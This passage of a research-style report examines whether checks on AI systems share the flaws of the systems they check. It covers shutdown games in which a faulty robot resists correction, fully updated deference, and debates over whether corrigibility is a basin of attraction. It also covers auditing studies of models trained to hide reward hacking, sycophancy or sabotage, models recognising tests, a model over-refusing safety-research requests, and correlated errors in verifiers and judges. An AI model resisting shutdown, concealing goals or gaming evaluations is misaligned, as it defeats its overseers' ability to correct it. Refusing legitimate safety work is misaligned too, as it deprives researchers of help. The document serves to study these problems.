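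The faulty robot always gambles because it expects to gain at least 2. It also can't learn from being told to play it safe. It calculates that the gamble is best whatever the human prefers, so it treats an order to avoid it as one of the rare random mistakes it expects people to make. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the human stands to lose 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Even if every other case goes as well as possible, the average payoff is about −1.

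Carey then added a chance for the human to order a shutdown after the robot chooses the gamble but before she suffers the loss. This made no difference, because the faulty robot expected to do better by carrying on. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can do well by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the robot gambles anyway. A working robot then earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, so the average is 0.9.

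This works only if the robot can't avoid the point where the human can give the order. If the faulty robot can go around that point, it does, and the expected loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because a large enough reward makes the working robot shut down too, and the human gets nothing. Carey also tried compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down. This succeeded when the detour left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when it left the robot even slightly better off.

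The earlier proofs don't rule this out because they assume that the robot forms the correct beliefs about the human's preferences from the evidence. The faulty robot interprets the evidence with the wrong formula, so more evidence may not help. Carey chose the numbers to make one error decisive, so the game isn't evidence of how often real systems would have such errors. But it shows that a robot can lose its incentive to accept correction in exactly the cases where people need to correct it.

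A check for faulty models can fail in the same way. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should begin by obeying the human while testing how well its model predicts her choices, and should keep obeying her if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, the robot always predicts that single action, and its model passes the test. The robot then stops deferring to her and performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

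Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system even when its goals, prior beliefs or categories are wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

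### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky raised a related objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI lets people correct it because they know something it doesn't. But it could also keep running, learn what they know by observing them, and then act without them. If it is more capable than people, it will expect this to work better than being switched off.

The off-switch game can illustrate this. Deferring to the human who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.55. If the robot could disable the switch, study her until it was certain whether the act was good, and then decide for itself, it would get 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. A robot that expects to learn more later also has a reason to avoid being switched off while it is still uncertain.

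That outcome is fine if the possibilities the robot considered include the truth, since 9 is better for the human too, but disastrous if they don't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is uncertain only about the colour, it might defer to people about that, but once it had learned the answer, their objections to the paperclips would give it no reason to stop.

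Making the AI permanently uncertain about its goal isn't an easy solution, because the AI can learn the goal from informative human behaviour and stop deferring, and it has no reason to defer if that behaviour is uninformative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that some uncertainty can remain even when the right goal is among those the AI considers. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and a person takes an action that is the only good choice under the true goal but one of two equally good choices under the other. An observer who assumes that people choose at random among equally good actions should give the true goal a probability of only two-thirds. But an AI that expects to learn nothing more can average over the remaining goals and act on the result, so this uncertainty need not make it defer.

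Some researchers think the objection demands too much of an AI. If people were desperately trying to shut it down, and its theory of human values gave that a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, a good reasoner should suspect that the theory was missing something and look for a new one. Scientists replaced Newton's physics that way, despite the strong evidence for it. The reply is reasonable for an AI that can invent hypotheses its designers never gave it, but it doesn't help the robots in the formal models, which can only redistribute probability among the possibilities they started with.

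### Whether a nearly correctable AI repairs itself

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues for optimism. Christiano proposes building agents that act on their overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference to be able to correct them. When she presses the off button, such an agent turns off because she wants it to, without first judging whether her reasons are good. An agent can predict that people want their off buttons to work, or that they don't want to be lied to, without an accurate model of everything they value. Christiano expects those predictions to improve as agents become more capable.

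He contrasts this with an agent that infers people's long-term values and defers only when deferring serves those values. A small error in the inferred values could make that agent and its overseer adversaries, and he thinks some error is inevitable. On this point he agrees with the critics of CIRL.

Christiano also thinks a corrigible agent would help to repair its remaining faults. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own goals, so it passes on any distortion in them, but a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's goals. Even if it knows those goals only roughly, it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano calls corrigibility a "basin of attraction" because many imperfect starting points would lead towards the same good result.

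The argument holds only if the flaw leaves intact the agent's willingness to accept correction and its ability to recognise what the overseer would consider a correction. Christiano accepts that an agent that learns corrigibility through training can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures. He suggests adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make the agent misbehave and train it on them.

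In 2024, Max Harms's *CAST* proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms also expected nearly corrigible AIs to help repair themselves, but disagreed that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would automatically make it corrigible.

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, argues that repeated repair will stop working too soon. Gillen imagines engineers who must build a cargo ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only on a lake. They will quickly fix every leak they can see, but to make the ship survive the storm, they also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

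Repeated repair would remove the flaws that show up in testing and leave the hidden ones, as with the floor that Rajput and colleagues predicted for training with an imperfect verifier. Here the AI also helps look for flaws, but Gillen doubts that it would help enough, because it can't predict any better than its developers how it will behave in conditions it has never encountered.

He worries about the conditions that arise after an AI has helped to run several large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. For example, it might have behaved well out of habit, and drop the habit after examining it. Or it might have sought an imagined overseer's approval only on subjects where the overseer knew more than it did, and there would be fewer of those subjects as it learned. Training against each bad behaviour as it appears might remove the cause, or might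 only teach the AI to pass the tests.

Gillen grants that better tools for finding flaws would improve the odds somewhat, but he still considers the approach "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test, and he admits that deliberately searching for flaws could make him overestimate the risk.

One reader asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it arose and report it while it still wanted to be corrected. Gillen agreed this could happen with gradual changes, such as the AI slowly coming to know more than its overseer, but thought most of the changes he had in mind would be sudden. The reader replied that people often take years to abandon a habit or a religion, even after the first doubts. Gillen answered that an AI able to modify itself would have far more options than a person trying to break a habit.

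Another reader pointed out that shipbuilders can imitate years of corrosion by leaving damaged parts in warm seawater, then test the parts' strength. Developers might likewise find ways to produce the later conditions early. But they would need a theory of which conditions matter, and Gillen says they lack one.

Gillen said his view that the AI isn't corrigible underneath was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because many different motives could produce the same good behaviour in tests, and training doesn't determine which one the AI ends up with. His pessimism depends on most of those motives failing later, and on the AI's willingness to be corrected being among the things that fail. If training tends to produce the simple motive of doing what the overseer wants, as Christiano expects, the number of other possible motives matters much less.

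Harms came to agree with much of the criticism. He now stresses that an AI can behave almost corrigibly while its design is far from corrigible, so the last improvement might require building an almost entirely new system. He also found a serious mistake in the formula he had proposed for a corrigible goal. The formula subtracted the value of one outcome from that of another, and an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible. None of the researchers who had read the work seemed to have noticed the mistake. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values as a whole, but according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, essentially nobody has tested his proposal in practice.

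## How inherited flaws are detected

A model can pass a test because a fix removed its flaw, or because the fix removed only the sign of the flaw that the test measures, as happened with the debiased word embeddings. *AuditBench* deliberately created the second situation by training models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or agreeing with them when they were wrong, and then training them not to admit it. Afterwards, the models admitted to the behaviours far less often but still showed them more than the original model did. A developer who tested the models only by asking them about the behaviours would have thought the second round of training had fixed them.

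Even a test that measures the flaw directly can't show that a check inherited it. Suppose a model approves 80% of its own wrong answers. It may be repeating the misreadings that produced them, but it may also approve almost anything, or the errors may be hard for anyone to spot. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often the model approves other models' wrong answers and how often other models approve its wrong answers.

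### Every model judges every model's errors

Researchers can get both comparisons from a crossed design, in which every verifier judges the same wrong answers from every model. Each judgment takes place in a fresh conversation, and nothing tells the verifier which model wrote the answer. (A metric called CAPA takes a different approach and measures how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy explains.)

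Suppose models A and B each produce 70 wrong answers, and each model judges all 140. The odds of acceptance are the number accepted divided by the number rejected.

| Verifier | Author of the wrong answers | Accepted | Rejected | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| A | B | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| B | A | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| B | B | 42 | 28 | 1.5 |

A's odds of accepting its own errors are six times its odds of accepting B's, while for B the ratio is only 1.5. But A's errors may simply be more convincing than B's, whoever judges them. Suppose the odds in each row are the product of the verifier's leniency, how convincing the author's errors are, and a factor *r* that applies only when a model judges its own errors. If we multiply the odds in the two rows where a model judges itself and divide by the odds in the other two, we get

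(6 × 1.5) / (1 × 1) = 9 = r²

Each verifier's leniency and the persuasiveness of each author's errors appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel, leaving *r* = 3. This odds ratio means that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer are three times as high if it wrote the answer itself. A value of 1 would mean that authorship makes no difference. With more than two models, researchers can estimate a separate ratio for each model.

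*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to six small open models that accept images as well as text, three of them specialised in medicine. The models answered questions from five public datasets of medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. When each model checked its own answers, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. All six models then judged each of 20,394 wrong answers, producing 122,364 judgments.

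To analyse them, the researchers used a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates some effects individually and treats others, such as the differences among thousands of questions, as random variation around an average:

log-odds of acceptance = verifier + author + dataset + own error + question + answer + (question and verifier)

The verifier term captures how lenient a verifier is, and the author term captures how convincing a model's errors are in general. The last three terms adjust for questions on which errors are hard to spot, unusually convincing answers, and questions that confuse a particular verifier. Jin and colleagues estimated the remaining effect, the own-error effect, separately for each verifier.

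| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of its own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 |
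| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 |

All six odds ratios are clearly above 1. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own. MedGemma's odds ratio of 8.53 would raise that 60% to 93%, not to 8.5 times the rate for other models' errors.

The last two columns come from a smaller experiment that tested whether models simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong. It used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. A general preference could therefore account for much of the effect. Jin and colleagues conclude that it can't account for all of it, because the 7.1-point difference between those two gaps is statistically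 significant. Without Gemma, however, the average difference would fall to 3.3 points. Phi-4 and MedGemma showed the opposite pattern, favoring their own answers more when those answers were right, by 7.1 points and 1.0 point respectively.

But a verifier can prefer its own answers without favouritism. If it checks answers by solving the problem again and comparing the results, it will tend to accept its own, right or wrong, because it would give the same answers again. To measure how often this happens, Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the models that wrote them the same questions again, without showing them the earlier answers. In 76% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it, and in only 8% was it right. This suggests that most of the errors were stable misreadings, though they note that a model's style of answering could also contribute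 to the own-error effect.

Marking the relevant part of the image didn't clearly help the verifiers either, but asking a narrower question worked better. If a model's second answer differed from its first, Jin and colleagues had it describe the smallest visible difference between the two, then check the image for that feature in a new conversation that showed it neither answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. This method can't help when the model repeats its error, because the two answers give it no difference to check.

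A fuller version of the method, MirageCheck, lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%. So the models could catch some of the errors they had missed without any change to their weights, but they remained poor verifiers. Medical images are also a hard case, since five models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general images.

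### Planted flaws and auditing games

A crossed design needs answers that can be marked right or wrong. Hidden goals and habits can't be marked this way, so researchers plant a known goal or habit in a model organism and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three of the four teams found it.

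Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something in its own replies may reveal it when writing as someone else. They also had the model continue raw text outside the chat format. In a later game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

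People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* therefore replaces them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

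The agent could always chat with the model and write its instructions. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
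| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the model's activations | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's message worked especially well on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. That model kept inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

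The agent often had useful evidence but didn't use it well. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered raw text continuation without a helper, it never tried the tool. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those investigations its questions followed up on Petri's ideas. The honesty direction made models confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The agent also misread good evidence. For example, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

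These failures come from the auditor's attention and reasoning, but they aren't evidence of inheritance. The auditor and the audited model came from different companies, and nobody compared auditors with and without the planted flaw. Bersia and Gaintseva made that comparison for oracles, which they trained on models with and without the same hidden word. A similar experiment with auditing agents would plant a behaviour in both an agent and its target, then compare how often that agent and an unaltered one found it.

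Ten guesses are also generous, because in a real audit somebody would have to investigate up to nine false leads for every correct guess, and would still get ten guesses to investigate for a model with no hidden behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for this reason. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and three successes are weak evidence, since an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

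In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours after holding hundreds of conversations with its targets. The success rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged over all tools, with the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. With these hardest models, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate compared with plain chat, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

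### Held-out tests, other model sizes and further training

The AuditBench researchers developed and tuned their tools on 12 of the easier models, all with the weaker training against confessing. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on document-trained models with this weaker training from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on models with the stronger training. Held-out testing on the harder models thus revealed a weakness that more testing on the original 12 would have missed. Methods for detecting flaws need held-out tests as much as methods for fixing them do.

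The flaws a held-out test can reveal depend on how it differs from the tests used to develop the fix. In the payment example, a programmer who had seen only the written specification could write a test that exposed the misreading shared by the code and its original test. If the model wrote a hundred more tests and set half aside, the held-out half would repeat the misreading. The programmer's test would still not reveal an error in the specification itself.

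Tests at another model size can reveal flaws inherited through the training signal. For example, consistency training usually reduced reward hacking in Africa and Mani's smaller models but made it worse in every run on their largest ones.

Further training can reveal whether a flaw that has disappeared from a model's output survives in its representations. For example, refitting a classifier after LEACE had erased gender brought back much of the bias. A developer could similarly train a whole model on harmless material and then test for the flaw again.

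Retraining a repaired model to see whether its flaw returns requires a control, because the new training could introduce the flaw by itself. If a repaired model becomes sycophantic again after 100 examples, but a model that was never sycophantic takes 5,000, the repair probably left most of the flaw in place. If both take 5,000, the new training is more likely to be the cause of the sycophancy.

### Tests that the audited model helped to build

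Many of these tests are software, and AI companies increasingly use models to write and maintain them. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

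Anthropic didn't think that letting Opus 4.6 help debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it posed a significant risk. The company considered dangerous, coherent goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and it had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the testing presumably relied on that infrastructure. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes the company for admitting this circularity without resolving it.

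Both of Anthropic's reasons also concern sabotage, but a model can damage a test without bad intent. Suppose a grading program wrongly treats an agent's risky action as acceptable. If the model that debugs the program also considers the action acceptable, it will fix the crashes and leave the error. Anthropic could measure this by planting the same errors in copies of the evaluation code and comparing how many Opus 4.6 and other models find. Errors that match Opus 4.6's known weaknesses would be the most informative.

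One of Anthropic's examples shows how a model's misjudgment could affect the tests it builds. The company asked Opus 4.6 to write a program that would make test prompts look more like ordinary use, so that models couldn't recognize them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused, treating the program as a way to undermine safety evaluations when its purpose was to improve them. Its activations suggested that it had in fact classified the request as harmful. It refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, down from around 60% for earlier models. A model that made the same mistake might instead agree to help and build a less realistic test, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

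The UK government's AI Security Institute told Anthropic about the refusals, though no employee had reported them interfering with work. The institute evidently phrased its requests differently, which exposed a problem that the company's own use of the model hadn't.

Anthropic also uses Claude models as graders. Opus 4.5 assessed Opus 4.6's behaviour in the company's automated audit, and it might have been lenient towards a related model. To test this, Anthropic gave graders records of AI agents at work, some of which contained unacceptable actions, and varied only whether the prompt attributed them to Claude or to another company's model. Two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave noticeably better scores when the prompt attributed the work to Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

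This is good evidence against favouritism based on a name, but the test can't detect a shared blind spot. None of the models tested had written the records, so the graders never faced errors they would have made themselves. Jin and colleagues instead hid the author's name and varied who had actually written the answer. Their verifiers could have passed Anthropic's test and still accepted too many of their own errors.

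*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, raises the same concern about a later model. It argues that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

By September 2026, Anthropic had added some checks that depend less on its own models. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the new model before release. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that external tests agreed with Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. This agreement helps confirm that one conclusion, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's internal tests of the model's goals share a blind spot with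 the model.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

Researchers can plant only the flaws they have thought of. An auditor that finds nine out of ten planted flaws may find a much smaller share of accidental ones, since these could be of a kind that neither the researchers nor the auditor has considered. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. AuditBench points out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model's representations, while a flaw from ordinary training could be spread more widely.

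Incidents can reveal some of the missing cases. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about the risk from its models. It then broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include impossible tasks, longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. But a test modelled on an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a flaw that has never caused a noticeable incident gives developers no incident to model a test on.

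A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic counts how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, and Opus 4.6 did so less often than its predecessor. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The post predicts that later versions will get better at telling them apart and mention it less. If so, the count could keep falling while the problem got worse.

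Anthropic also repeated some of its audits while suppressing the internal representations it associates with awareness of being tested. If a model behaves worse with them suppressed, its good behaviour in ordinary tests may have depended on recognising that it was being tested. If it behaves just as well, either the awareness made no difference or the model also encodes it in some way the researchers haven't found.

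## Whether separately built models fail independently

An obvious way to keep a check from sharing a model's flaws is to have someone else build the check. Engineers tried this with ordinary software. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several programmers write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the majority's output counts as correct. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, any given two will both fail on only one input in a million.

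Some safety systems relied on this reasoning. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different outputs. Neither safeguard works when both programs give the same wrong output.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

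In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that one set of tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

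Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

In the published counts, the average program failed on about 702 of the million cases, and the average pair failed together on about 13. A second program therefore eliminates more than 98% of the failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one of the million cases. In this report's terms, the conditional miss rate was about 1.8%, while the average program failed on only 0.07% of all cases.

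About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of the points, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused any of the shared faults. Attending the same university doesn't explain them either, because the shared faults they analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

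One explanation is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Another is that compilers and ordinary testing remove the unusual faults and leave those caused by misconceptions that programmers tend to share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

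The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that engineers could not calculate the method's reliability by assuming that the versions failed independently, not that the method was useless.

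The independence assumption is also hard to test where it matters most. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for extremely reliable software.

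### Difficulty and forced diversity

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For a given case x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

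P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any difference in difficulty makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the first term accounts for only about half a case in a million, so nearly all of the average pair's 13 joint failures come from the variance.

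Suppose half of a program's cases mainly involve geometry and half mainly involve arithmetic. Programs written with method A fail on 2% of the geometry cases and 18% of the arithmetic cases. Programs written with method B fail on 18% of the geometry cases and 2% of the arithmetic cases. Every program fails on 10% of cases overall, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of them.

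| Pair of programs | Both fail on geometry | Both fail on arithmetic | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two by method A | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One by each method | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

For the pair that uses method A, θ has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.08², so the probability that both programs fail is 0.1² + 0.08² = 0.0164. The mixed pair fails together less often than two independent programs would.

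Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. With a separate difficulty for each method, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and it will be if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Engineers use the term forced diversity for requiring teams to use different methods instead of hoping that separate teams will differ. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that this could, in theory, make joint failures rarer than if the methods failed independently. But it is hard to know in advance which methods have opposite weaknesses. If rounding confuses programmers whichever method they use, requiring two methods won't help with rounding.

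Majority voting can even increase the failure rate. Suppose one case in twenty is difficult, 60% of programs fail on each difficult case, and no program fails on any other case. A single program then fails on 3% of cases on average. A vote among three fails on 3.2%, and a vote among nine on 3.7%, because a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on the difficult cases.

Eckhardt and Lee defined difficulty relative to a group of programmers. Borderline angles were difficult in the 1986 experiment partly because several students didn't know enough about rounding. People trained in numerical analysis would probably have found them much easier. A shared misconception can therefore look like difficulty until someone outside the group attempts the same cases.

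N-version programming was expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that programmers are experimenting with it again, now that language models have made extra versions cheap. A customer could have models from several companies write or check the code. How much that helps depends on how similar the models' errors are.

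### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Observed agreement |
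|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Some of this agreement doesn't require any connection between the models. For example, a wrong option may be the result of a common arithmetic slip. But some pairs agreed too often for such slips to be the whole explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

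On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce a group that is less diverse than it looks.

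Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, out of a benchmark of more than 12,000. On one of them, all 37 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

Flawed questions could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions and every model answers those questions correctly. They would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of all questions, and 30% of those of a better model marked wrong on 10%. Two good models would then seem to share more errors than two weak ones, even if their real mistakes were no more alike.

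Shared errors distort evaluations when one model's answers are used to grade another's. Kim and colleagues tested this using the most accurate model from each company as the judge. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake, so every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked a stronger model's correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

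Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have gotten none. Weak applicants would do badly with any competent screener, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the other 19 firms to correct the mistake.

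### Measuring similarity beyond accuracy

Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will agree on at least 81% of them, even if they are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, that allows for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. A model usually gives each option a probability, so Goel and colleagues calculate the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, and average this over the questions. The expected agreement of two independent models is c_exp. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has *m* options, then

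c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

For example, two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options should agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, then κ = (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative κ means that they agree less often. The maximum is 1.

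The formula adjusts for how accurate each model is, but it treats all questions as equally difficult. As Eckhardt and Lee's result implies, two unrelated models will score above 0 if the same questions are hard for both. A high CAPA score therefore shows that errors are correlated, but not that one model inherited them from another or that both learned them from the same source.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy, and the correlations for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small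 Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Excluding a model from judging its own work does not guarantee a neutral judge. Another model's bias depends on how similar the two models' errors are, and knowing which companies built them is only a rough guide to that similarity.

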